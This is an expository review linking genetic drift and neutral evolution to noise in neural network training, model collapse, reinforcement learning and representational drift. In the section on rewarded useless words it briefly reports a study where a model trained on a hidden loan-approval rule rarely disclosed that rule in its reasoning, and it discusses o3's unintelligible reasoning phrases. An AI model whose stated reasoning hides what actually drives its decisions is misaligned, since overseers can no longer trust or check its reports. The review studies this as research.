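The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M sets how far θ moves in each direction for a given force. The bias b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise that averages to zero. In a population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, because selection can only act where individuals differ. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate, which is the same for every weight. If the members of a population are nearly alike, the regression slopes in the Price equation become ordinary gradients, so the same law describes a single set of weights.

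In Frank's account, averaging the gradients from a batch turns gradient descent into a "quasi-population method". Where the noise is stronger than the gradient, the weights wander around the path that noiseless training would have taken. The positions they visit then form a population spread over time, and smaller batches strengthen this effect.

The law explains well why the equations for selection and gradient descent look so similar, but it explains little about noise. Frank adds the noise term ξ to complete the law and does not derive it from sampling, so any noise with a mean of zero would fit. A batch is also not a population of networks, because its examples all supply gradients at the same set of weights, whereas each organism in a population supplies its own genotype. Training does visit different weights over time, but these can stand in for a population only if the run travels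 widely, and moving a substantial distance along the equal-loss set can take on the order of 1/η² steps.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, makes the same criticism of Frank's noise term and derives a replacement from population genetics. The derivation follows one lineage in an asexual population whose genotypes are lists of numbers, as a network's weights are. If φ is the lineage's average genotype and V its variance, then to a good approximation

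φ(next) = φ + V∇log F(φ) + ξ

where F is fitness in the current environment. The variance V plays the part of the learning rate. F changes at random from one generation to the next, which makes the gradient random, just as drawing a new minibatch does. Genetic drift is the separate term ξ, which appears because Grimmer keeps the lineage's variance small by following a randomly chosen part of it in each generation.

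Ordinary minibatch training has the random gradient but not ξ. Grimmer has to add ξ to turn it into a faithful simulation of evolution, and its size is not a free choice. If mutation adds a variance of μ² per generation, ξ must have variance

μ² − (V(next) − V)

At a constant learning rate, this is μ² in every direction, regardless of the loss. Lowering V from 0.010 to 0.009 increases the variance of ξ by 0.001.

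Grimmer illustrates the role of ξ with a maze in which fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors and falls to zero at the walls. In the middle of a corridor the gradient is zero, so only ξ moves the lineage, which eventually wanders out of the maze. If Grimmer always follows the most typical part of the lineage instead of a random part, ξ disappears and the lineage never leaves. Minibatch noise would not help the lineage leave, because the gradient is zero in every environment.

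In this derivation, Grimmer unusually treats the whole population as deterministic, so ξ reflects only the choice of which part to follow. Most biologists regard genetic drift as a real sampling error in a finite population. But on either account, the fluctuating environment and the sampling of individuals are distinct sources of randomness.

### Batch size as population size

Minibatch noise could still imitate genetic drift numerically, with some combination of training settings in place of the effective population size. The natural candidate is batch size divided by learning rate. Over one unit of training time, which takes 1/η steps, the variance of the noise adds up to

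(1/η) × η²Σ/B = (η/B)Σ

so η/B takes the place of 1/2N. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, B/η is 1,280, and doubling both settings leaves it unchanged. This fits the finding by Mingard and colleagues that a different learning rate could compensate for a change in batch size.

The correspondence would work well if the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights. Training would then visit weights according to a Boltzmann distribution with η/B as the temperature, just as 1/N acts as the temperature in Sella and Hirsh's result. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (2026) derives such noise for an evolutionary algorithm that tries one small mutation at a time.

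Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto showed in 2018 that minibatch noise in deep networks is very uneven across directions. The covariance matrix of the minibatch gradients had a rank as low as 1 per cent of its dimension, so the noise acted in only about one in a hundred independent directions. They proved that with such uneven noise, training generally leads to the low points of some function other than the loss. The weights can also keep moving around closed loops instead of settling.

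No single effective population size fits, as a case with two weights shows. Suppose the loss is equally steep in both directions, but the noise has 100 times the variance in one of them. In the long run, the variance of the weights is also 100 times as large in that direction. An effective population size estimated from this spread would be 100 times smaller for that direction than for the other. Along an exact symmetry there is no noise, at least to first order, so the estimate would be infinite.

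Uneven noise also occurs in biology. Effective population size varies along a genome because selection on one gene also affects nearby variants. But the noise on a weight depends on what the weight does, while the strength of genetic drift on a neutral variant does not depend on what the variant does. No choice of population sizes can reproduce the loops either, because in Sella and Hirsh's equilibrium jumps from genotype A to genotype B are exactly as frequent as jumps back, which leaves no net circulation.

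Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, approached the question from the other side and gave a population its own minibatches. In their model, every individual draws an environment at random in each generation, reproduces according to its fitness there, and passes on its genotype but not its environment. When selection is strong and mutation is rare, the extra randomness simply lowers the effective population size to about

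N/(1 + V/f²)

where f is the population's average fitness and V is the variance of fitness across environments. For 128 individuals with an average fitness of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this gives about 102.

Ferretti and colleagues had to neglect the part of the noise that differs between genotypes to get this formula. In their full simulations with 128 individuals, the population often settled on genotypes that did slightly worse on average but more evenly across environments. This shift was much larger than the effect of order 1/N, less than 1 per cent here, that a rough estimate had suggested. Sampling noise weakened when one of these genotypes took over, which helped to keep the population there. Minibatch noise produces this kind of directed motion in networks, and a change in population size cannot fully represent it.

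Randomness also has a weaker effect in the model than in real minibatch training, because each individual has its own environment and much of the randomness averages out over the population. A training batch acts on the whole network at once, more like a change of weather that affects every individual.

### Models that learn from their own output

Some training does sample a finite population. Suppose a simple language model stores only the probability of each word. It produces 100 words, and a new model sets each word's probability to its share of those 100. The new model then produces another 100 words, and so on. This is the Wright–Fisher model, with words in place of gene variants and 100 outputs in place of 2N gene copies. The sampling is also indiscriminate, since a word's meaning and usefulness don't affect how well it does. It therefore counts as genetic drift on both the process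 view and the outcome view, if words can stand in for genes.

One measure of diversity is the chance that two words drawn from the model differ. On average it falls by 1 per cent a round, because two draws from the new model have a 1 in 100 chance of picking the same one of the 100 outputs. At that rate it halves in about 69 rounds; with 10,000 outputs per round, it would take about 6,900. A word with a share of 0.3 has a 0.3 probability of eventually becoming the only word the model produces.

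In 2010, Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths proved that a chain of language learners, each learning from the previous learner's speech, is equivalent to a Wright–Fisher model with mutation. The learners' prior expectations play the role of mutation. Suppose a learner with two possible words adds half a count to each before calculating their probabilities. A word that never appeared in 100 examples then has a probability of 0.5/101, or about 0.5 per cent, so it can return later, as a lost gene variant can return by mutation.

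In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in machine learning, where it is called model collapse. They fine-tuned a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before, and found that the output got worse and that improbable content disappeared first. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets such losses of diversity in language models as fixation by genetic drift, and says that the literature on collapse had largely overlooked the connection.

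*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk of the model's parameters, with a step size set by the number of samples per round. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) credits Xu and colleagues with proving that diversity vanishes with high probability when the number of samples is fixed. It adds that a biased fitting method can pull the parameters steadily in one direction. Shumailov and colleagues likewise listed sources of error besides sampling, such as networks that can't represent the data exactly and training that doesn't find the best fit. Genetic drift is therefore only one cause of collapse in real models.

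The biological model also suggests remedies. If each of the 100 outputs has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a word from the original data, these words act like migrants from the mainland, and the model keeps about 95 per cent of its original diversity indefinitely. Shumailov and colleagues found that their language model degraded much less when they kept 10 per cent of the original data. Another option is to keep all the earlier data and add each round's outputs to it. The sample then grows, and by the same calculation diversity never falls by more than a total of about 0.6 per cent. Neutral theory makes better predictions here than it does for minibatch noise because the assumptions of the Wright–Fisher model hold almost exactly.

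### Equally good answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a harder case. The model answers a question several times, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. A common method gives each answer credit based on how far its mark is above or below the group average. Two ways of reaching the right answer get equal credit, so they look like neutral variants, and the group is a finite sample, as in genetic drift.

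Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, tested whether sampling alone can eliminate one of two equally good types of answer. Their toy model chose among 300 possible answers. Two types, with 20 answers each, were correct, and both were equally likely at the start. They would have stayed equally likely with unlimited samples, but their probabilities diverged with groups of 8, 16 or 32 answers, generally more in smaller groups.

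In a larger set of 900 runs, some of which started with types of unequal size, Li and colleagues recorded when a type became so rare that a group would contain less than one example of it on average. This happened within 1,000 steps in 832 runs. The type recovered over the next 200 steps in only 2.6 per cent of those. The toy model thus reproduced several features of genetic drift, including a stronger effect in smaller samples and a loss of types that is hard to reverse.

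But the process is not neutral in Kimura's sense, because common answers gain on average. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, calculated the expected change per step for two correct answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂:

expected change in log(π₁/π₂) = ηAK(π₁ − π₂)

Here K is the group size and A is the credit that each correct answer receives. Training reinforces the more common answer more often because it is sampled more often. For example, with η = 0.01, A = 1, K = 8, π₁ = 0.3 and π₂ = 0.2, the ratio π₁/π₂ grows by about 0.8 per cent in one step, and the growth speeds up as the gap widens. A biologist would call this positive frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant does better the more common it is.

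In Lochab and colleagues' experiments, the answer that started out most likely came to dominate. When all the correct answers started out equally likely, the winner was arbitrary. So chance breaks the tie, after which reinforcement widens the lead. Many repeated runs would make it easy to separate the two effects. If an answer starts with 60 per cent of the total probability of the correct answers, genetic drift predicts that it will take over in 60 per cent of runs, and reinforcement of the leader predicts that it will do so more often.

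The randomness also ends differently from genetic drift, which continues until one variant reaches fixation. *DSDR* (2026) notes that when every answer in a group is correct, each answer's score equals the group average, so none receives any credit. A model that has become reliable therefore keeps whatever mixture of answers it has left, unless other terms in its training change it.

Full-size language models lose variety for further reasons. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that when strategies earn different rewards and the best is far enough ahead of the next, it takes nearly all the probability, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Selection causes this loss of variety without any need for chance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied entropy collapse, in which a model's probability concentrates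 on a few possible next tokens (words or parts of words). It traces the collapse mainly to tokens that receive positive credit, which also points to reinforcement more than to neutral sampling.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that once a model concentrates on a few answers to questions it has solved, its answers to unsolved questions become less varied too. Because a network uses the same weights for all questions, a loss of variety on some can spread to others, whereas the fixation of a neutral variant in a population does not affect an unlinked gene.

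How much variety real models lose depends on the test. Li and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights by the standard method. On primary-school mathematics problems, its success rate rose from 46.9 to 52.7 per cent with one attempt but fell from 77.6 to 75.5 per cent with eight, as expected if it had become more reliable but less varied. Averaged over six sets of problems, however, its success rate with eight attempts rose slightly.

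### Useless words that get rewarded

Neutral variants can also spread by hitchhiking, which means they spread through a population along with a beneficial mutation close to them on the same chromosome. Reinforcement learning can make words more frequent in a model's answers in a similar way, because the common method gives every token in a successful answer the same credit, whether or not it contributed.

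Suppose that four of eight answers are correct, and that a useless phrase occurs in four of the eight by coincidence. The phrase has a 51 per cent chance of appearing in exactly two correct answers, and then it gains no credit. It has a 24 per cent chance of appearing mostly in correct answers, which gains it credit, and the same chance of appearing mostly in wrong ones, which loses it credit. These gains and losses cancel on average over many groups, so coincidence alone changes the phrase's frequency only at random. But if the model tends to write the phrase when it is about to answer correctly, for whatever reason, the phrase gains credit steadily even though deleting it would change nothing.

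The result may be vestigial reasoning, steps that a model writes before answering but does not need. *Do models say what they learn?* provides a possible example. Researchers trained a language model with 7 billion weights to decide on loan applications, and rewarded it for following a simple hidden rule, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned to follow the rule but rarely mentioned nationality in its reasoning. In an informal follow-up, the trained model had to answer without writing any reasoning, and its accuracy fell only slightly.

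The follow-up shows that the written reasoning was mostly unnecessary by the end of training, but not that hitchhiking put it there. The original model already wrote out reasoning before this training, and the reasoning may have persisted because nothing removed it. Tracking individual phrases during training would help distinguish these explanations, since a hitchhiking phrase should become more common while the success rate is rising and then level off. The phrases would also have to be harmless, and a penalty on long answers would make every useless word slightly harmful, much as weight decay does with spare parts of a network.

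A similar process may explain stranger wording, such as the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* suggests that such phrases were not an efficient code, and that the model's way of writing had changed slowly with no incentive against it. Nobody has shown this for o3, but repeated training runs could test it. If the change was neutral, each run should produce different odd phrases. The runs should produce similar ones if the phrases are a useful code or come from a bias already present in the original model.

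## Measuring whether a network wanders at constant loss

Researchers can measure what minibatch noise does to a network once the loss has levelled off. Suppose a weight takes 10,000 steps of 0.01 each, for a total path length of 100. If every step goes the same way, the weight ends up 100 from where it started. If each step is equally likely to go up or down, most of them cancel, and the typical displacement is only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. So if the weights are wandering, their paths should be much longer than their displacements, the displacements should grow with the square root of time, and the displacements of repeated runs from the same point should average out to zero.

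A long path with a small displacement is weak evidence of wandering by itself. A weight that shakes around a fixed value produces the same pattern, although its displacement soon stops growing. Random motion can also mask a steady bias. If the steps in the example average +0.0001, the bias moves the weight by 1 in 10,000 steps, about as far as chance does. After a million steps, the bias has moved it by 100 and chance by about 10. Repeating the run makes the bias detectable much sooner. Averaging over 100 copies of the 10,000-step run shrinks the random part to about 0.1, which makes a shift of 1 obvious.

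### A test without noise

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, looked for wandering in a network with 83 weights and biases. The network sorted irises into three species from four measurements of each flower. They trained it on 120 flowers, using all of them at every step, with a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained 20 copies whose starting weights differed from the original's by at most 10⁻⁸. The loss curves of the copies coincided, but in the long run their weights kept moving away from the original's. Starting differences as small as 10⁻¹⁴ and as large as 10⁻² gave similar results.

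Danovski and colleagues conjectured that this was neutral drift, their name for a random walk among settings of equal loss. Many weights seemed irrelevant, since setting them to zero one at a time barely changed the loss. To test the conjecture, they compared each weight's displacement with the length of its path. Wandering weights should have had long paths and small displacements, but no weights did. Displacement rose roughly in proportion to path length, so they concluded that "naive neutral drift is an unlikely explanation".

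Their preferred explanation is that the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so training keeps enlarging the outputs even after the network classifies the flowers correctly. The weights then move slowly away from zero, and copies heading for different minima move apart.

The result is less informative about minibatch training than it looks, because the run used full batches and so had no minibatch noise to cause a random walk. The comparison also covered a single run from its first step, so it included the initial learning, when we would expect weights to move fairly directly. The experiment does show that networks with the same loss can move steadily apart without wandering, so separation alone is not evidence of wandering.

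At a learning rate of 1, tiny differences between copies grew exponentially at first, a sign of chaos. Full-batch training can therefore be unpredictable in practice if the steps are large enough, but Danovski and colleagues compared the paths at the low rate.

### Representations that keep turning

Better evidence comes from work prompted by recordings of mouse brains. In 2021 Schoonover and colleagues reported that the neurons responding to a smell gradually change over days, although the mice still identify it. The responses to familiar smells changed more slowly. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift, and it does not involve genes.

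*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) examines whether the randomness of training could make a network's internal representation drift at constant loss. The network has two layers of linear neurons and learns to reproduce its input. It is trained on one random example per step, with some weight decay. The first layer can rotate the pattern of hidden activity by any angle without changing the loss, as long as the second layer rotates it back.

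As with any exact symmetry, no single gradient step has a component along such a rotation. The hidden activity still rotates, because a random step pushes the weights slightly off the equal-loss set and later steps bring them back to a slightly different point on it. All the rotated solutions are alike, even in their gradient noise, so the shift is equally likely to go either way.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov calculated how fast this happens. If the input consists of n independent random numbers with variance 1, and γ is the strength of the weight decay, the diffusion rate is

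D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

and the average squared angle after t steps is 2Dt, as long as the angle is small. The learning rate η appears to the third power. Two of those powers come from the length of a step, and the third from how far the noise pushes the weights off the equal-loss set. With n = 10, γ = 0.04 and η = 0.005, the hidden activity for a given input would need about two billion steps to turn by 6 degrees. At ten times the learning rate, it would need about two million.

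They checked the theory by training more than 10,000 copies of the network from the same starting point, each on different random examples. The measured rates matched the calculated ones very closely. They also made one input more frequent than the rest. Their formula for large networks implies that an input that appears half the time turns at about 46 per cent of the rate of the others, which fits the finding about familiar smells.

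A follow-up paper, *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025), reports the same kind of motion in four networks with different learning rules. Much of the noise driving this motion came from parts of the input that the network had learned to ignore. In the simplest of the four, an example disturbs the weights only if it contains both something the network represents and something it ignores. If the ignored parts all vary equally, doubling their number doubles the rate of drift.

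These calculations assume a late stage of training in which no directed motion remains. That assumption is reasonable for rotations of a linear layer, but the calculations do not cover earlier training or networks whose neurons can switch off.

### Sparser first, random later

Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, found that a network can move in a consistent direction for a long time before it wanders randomly. They trained a network of ReLU neurons to predict what an animal walking along a corridor would see next, and added a small random change to every weight at each step. The loss soon levelled off. Over a much longer period, more and more hidden neurons became inactive, while the remaining active neurons became more informative about the animal's position.

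Ratzon and colleagues then varied the task, the learning rule and the noise in 1,151 simulations. Nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow directed motion. Networks with the same settings reached the same final share of active neurons, which undirected motion would not explain. Ordinary gradient descent without noise produced no change after the loss levelled off. Noisy updates tend to leave neurons silent because small changes to a silent neuron's weights do not affect the output. The theory of directed motion predicts this push toward flatter regions.

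Once the activity stopped getting sparser, the motion became undirected. Individual neurons still changed what they responded to, but the overall statistics stayed the same.

| Phase | Loss | Share of active neurons | What each neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Directed motion | Constant | Changes | Changes |
| Wandering | Constant | Constant | Changes |

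The phases overlap, and the table shows what is visible while each one dominates. Ratzon and colleagues also ran the published code of an earlier model that others had used to study a random walk, and found a period of growing sparseness before the random walk. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's result is compatible with theirs because it describes the phase in the last row.

Recordings from rodents fit this sequence. In four datasets from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, the number of active cells fell as the animals got used to a place, and the active cells carried more information about position. Both measures were stable in a fifth dataset, where the mice had already known the place for six to nine days. *Stability through plasticity* describes a separate model with the same order of events.

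Most of these simulations added noise directly to the weights, including along the equal-loss set, where the minibatch noise of ordinary training can be weak or absent. When the noise was in the target answers instead, activity still became sparser, but fewer neurons fell completely silent. The direction of the motion therefore depends on the noise as well as on the network.

### Image networks late in training

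For larger networks, researchers usually measure how the squared distance from a late checkpoint grows with the number of steps t. If it grows as tᶜ, then c is 1 for a random walk and 2 for a straight line. When c is not 1, the growth is called anomalous diffusion.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, resumed training five standard image networks whose performance had converged. Over ten more passes through the data, the steps stayed about the same length and the networks kept moving away from where they were when training resumed. The exponent could be above or below 1, depending on the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

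Kunin and colleagues attribute this to oscillation of the weights. In a ResNet-18, they plotted position against velocity along two of the directions in which the loss curves most, and saw noisy rotations. A higher learning rate makes successive steps cancel more, so the network travels away more slowly even though each step is longer. But the plotted directions are steep, and a network wanders at constant loss along flat ones. An exponent above 1 does not prove directed motion, because it also arises when steps stay positively correlated over a long time with no preferred direction.

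### Language models late in training

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, made the same measurement on five Pythia language models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the exponent for the weights was between 0.83 and 1.1, close to that of a random walk. The exponent for the probabilities that the models gave to 10,000 texts was only 0.15 to 0.33. With exponents of 0.9 and 0.2, ten times as many steps produce about 8 times the squared distance between weights but only 1.6 times the squared distance between outputs.

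Most of the movement therefore has little lasting effect on the models' predictions, as we would expect if the models wander mainly in directions that hardly affect the loss. But the distance is summed over hundreds of millions of weights or more, so a steady shift in a small fraction of them would not show up in it. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) also tests a model of slower-than-random movement on small language and vision networks.

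Wilam (2026) made the most detailed measurements in *Representational drift in a code model*, following OpenCoder-1.5B through two trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. Wilam picked 169 elements of the Python programming language, such as the *for* loop, and identified the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most to each. For 16 of these elements, the grammar restricts what can come next at certain points, so Wilam could track the loss there, which had mostly stopped falling after 4 per cent of training.

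For each of the 169 elements, the set of responding neurons kept changing throughout training. By the end, a typical set from the 4 per cent mark had kept only 14 per cent of its members. Removing the current set then did clearly more harm than removing random neurons, but removing the old set did not. The turnover was still partly constrained, since 57 per cent of the neurons that left a set later returned, while only 17 per cent of similar neurons outside the set at the same time later entered it.

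Wilam also compared the weights of one layer with a random walk, assuming that each step moves a weight by about the learning rate, 0.0003. Over 25,000 steps, a weight moving in a straight line would end up 7.5 from its starting point, and one on a random walk would end up about 0.047 away. Over stretches of that length, the weights actually moved roughly 0.03 early in training and 0.014 late in training, or about 0.65 and 0.30 of the random-walk distance. These ratios are rough because the release does not name the optimiser. Their decline is more reliable, and it suggests a random walk inside a shrinking region.

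Contrary to a prediction by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, common elements of Python did not keep their neurons longer than rare ones. The prediction came from a linear network trained by plain gradient descent, so its failure does not refute the theory for such networks, but it does count against applying the theory directly to language models. Wilam favours the view that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that noise moves the model among them. New learning may also displace old neurons, since the model's overall loss was still falling, though the evidence for this was weak.

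Wilam's model also came to depend more on the current neurons. At the 4 per cent mark, removing them raised the loss by 0.25 more than removing random ones did, and by the end the difference was 0.40, with wide margins of error. Growing dependence at constant loss would result from a ratchet or from the model concentrating a function in the neurons that respond most strongly, and the test does not distinguish the two.

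Some turnover has a clear direction. Wilam cites a 2026 study of how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. After accuracy settled, the attention heads involved kept changing, and the number of neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen.

### A random walk with a population size

The closest match to a pure random walk comes from a training method that resembles evolution. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned two language models of 3 and 4 billion weights with evolution strategies. Each step makes N randomly altered copies of the model, scores them, and moves the weights toward the copies that scored better. In directions that do not affect the score, the better copies are better for unrelated reasons, so the weights move at random. If α is the step size and T the number of steps, the variance of each weight's displacement should be

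α²T/N

With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and T = 500, a weight should typically move by 0.003. Hoy and colleagues found that the total squared displacement grew at 96.4 per cent of the predicted rate in one model and 102.4 per cent in the other, with no constants adjusted to fit. The variance is inversely proportional to N, as in genetic drift, and does not depend on the weight's function. The main exceptions were the few weights that set the scale of activity between layers. Many of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off, as expected if the task limited how far they could move.

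Hoy and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that calculates gradients. Under GRPO, squared displacement levelled off within about 50 of 79 steps, which they take as evidence of targeted changes instead of a random walk. However, they steadily lowered the learning rate during training. If it reached zero at the last step, even a random walk would have reached 95 per cent of its final squared displacement by step 50. The levelling off is therefore weak evidence against wandering, although GRPO's changes were also concentrated in far fewer directions.

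### Which directions wander

The evidence that minibatch noise makes a network wander is strongest for rotations of a hidden layer, where theory and thousands of repeated runs agree, but only in small linear networks. The balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights moves in a directed way rather than wandering, and so does the number of active neurons until it reaches its limit. After that, the set of neurons doing a given job can keep changing. Studies of large language models found that the overall movement looks like a random walk or something slower, but they did not separate the directions that leave the loss unchanged from the rest.

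None of the studies of large networks started many copies from one late checkpoint, trained them on different batches and averaged their displacements, which would be the most direct way to find a weak common direction. The studies also did not track a discrete feature, such as which frequencies an adding network uses. Researchers could do this by continuing to train with minibatches after the loss has levelled off and checking whether a network that uses frequency 14 ever replaces it with another.

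## Whether solutions of equal loss are really equal

Chance can explain a feature of a trained network only if the alternatives are neutral, meaning that training favours none of them. Equal loss does not guarantee neutrality, because two networks with the same loss can differ on other measures.

| What differs | Example | Can training respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | One network is slightly less confident about the training sums | Yes, through the gradient |
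| Test loss | One network has memorised its sums, the other can add | No |
| Behaviour on other kinds of data | Only one network copes with unusual sentences | No |
| Size of the weights | One network still contains a useless part | Yes, if the run uses weight decay |

A training step depends only on the gradients of the training examples and on weight decay. Differences in training loss or weight size can therefore make training more likely to reach one solution than another, as can differences in gradient size when minibatch noise causes directed motion. Differences in test loss or in behavior on other data don't affect which solution training reaches, but they can make it matter which of the equally good solutions the network ends up with.

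A network's accuracy on new data can change greatly while its training loss stays nearly flat. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks to add modulo 31, using all the training sums at every step. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every network got all its training sums right and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while accuracy on new sums rose from zero to more than 90 per cent. In a small transformer, the training loss rose during the improvement, so a fall in training loss can't explain it. The weights kept moving because of weight decay and because the training method took steps of the same length however small the gradient was.

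### Equal scores, different behaviour

The best-known example of hidden differences comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top. On new examples of the same kind, they scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time on average.

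McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs that expose a shortcut, in which a model assumes that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on the shortcut will answer that it does. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, and from 5 to 55 per cent over all the pairs designed to defeat this shortcut, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

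The copies also form groups in weight space. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues. Dividing the 100 copies by how well they handled the difficult pairs gave essentially the same groups as dividing them by whether low-loss paths connected them.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that training favors neither kind of solution, but the evidence that the two have exactly equal loss is incomplete, because the study compared accuracies rather than training losses. Some of the ordinary examples that all 100 copies got wrong had heavy word overlap between the two sentences, although the second did not follow from the first. The shortcut therefore slightly hurts performance even on ordinary data, which makes it nearly neutral at best.

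In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data. If doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions before photographing them, for example, the networks that do best on those photographs will all rely on the ink and have trouble without it. In an underspecified problem, networks that differ only in their random seed have different weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They add that ruling out the badly behaved networks need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data, as we would expect if the choice among equally accurate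 networks is neutral.

Some of the variation between runs comes only from the limited size of the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image network 60,000 times with different seeds. After 64 passes through the data, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy on 10,000 test images. But the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of those images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

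Jordan found that the errors were almost independent. Each image has its own chance of fooling a run, and a mistake on one image hardly changes the odds of a mistake on another. Independent errors alone would give the accuracies a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. Since variances add, the real differences in quality have a standard deviation of only about

√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points

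The table compares this case with three others. The BERT models had to decide whether two sentences mean the same.

| Network | Runs | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimate for unlimited test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, 4 passes | 60,000 | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| Image network, 64 passes | 60,000 | 0.15 points | 0.03 points |
| BERT, smaller version | 1,000 | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
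| BERT, larger version | 1,000 | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The fully trained image networks are about equally good, but they get different images wrong. The larger BERT's training is unstable, however, and some of its runs really are worse than others.

Jordan's reasoning also applies to the 100 copies of BERT. Given how often they agreed, independent errors could produce a range of up to about 0.9 points on the standard test, so most of the observed 1.2-point range may be noise. On the swapped sentences, the standard deviation was 17 points, while independent errors would give at most 5 even on a test of 100 pairs, so those differences are real. Jordan also found larger differences when the test data were unlike the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

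More recent results from language models fit this pattern. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss, was relatively stable, but accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. Some of that spread may be test-set noise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), average scores differed by 0.5 points among three seeds, but scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6. An extra training stage appeared to change the grammar score by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, depending on the seed.

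Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of models trained from different seeds become similar faster and more reliably for common words than for rare ones. Common words contribute more to the loss, so training probably allows less variation in how models predict them.

### The same picture from different internals

Two networks can also give the same output for every input and still work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows its output for every input. The activity of each hidden neuron also forms a picture.

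One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that generated them. To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues kept the bred network's layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it with gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

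The bred network built the skull out of symmetrical parts, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because separate parts of the network draw the two sides of the skull, and entangled, because features that should be independent change together.

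When people breed networks that draw pictures, selection can favour good internal organisation even among networks that draw the same picture. A network with orderly internals produces more appealing mutants, so people are more likely to choose its descendants. Large populations become robust to mutation in a similar way. Gradient descent on one picture involves no mutants, so it lacks this selection for better organisation. Whether a feature is neutral therefore depends on the search method as well as on the loss.

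A mathematical analysis of two-layer linear networks supports this. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found that robustness to noise in the weights, the analogue of mutation, forces a network's internals to reflect the task, whereas low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

One objection to the skull comparison is that the trained network's features might be orderly but spread over many neurons, so that looking at one neuron at a time would miss them. Kumar and colleagues reply that changing all the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how the activity is divided up, still produced disorder in the trained network and meaningful changes in the bred one. They also accept that gradient descent may not be the cause. In a 2011 experiment, evolution towards a fixed target picture produced more bloated networks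 than Picbreeder had, so the cause may be the fixed target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but less neatly organised than the human-bred one.

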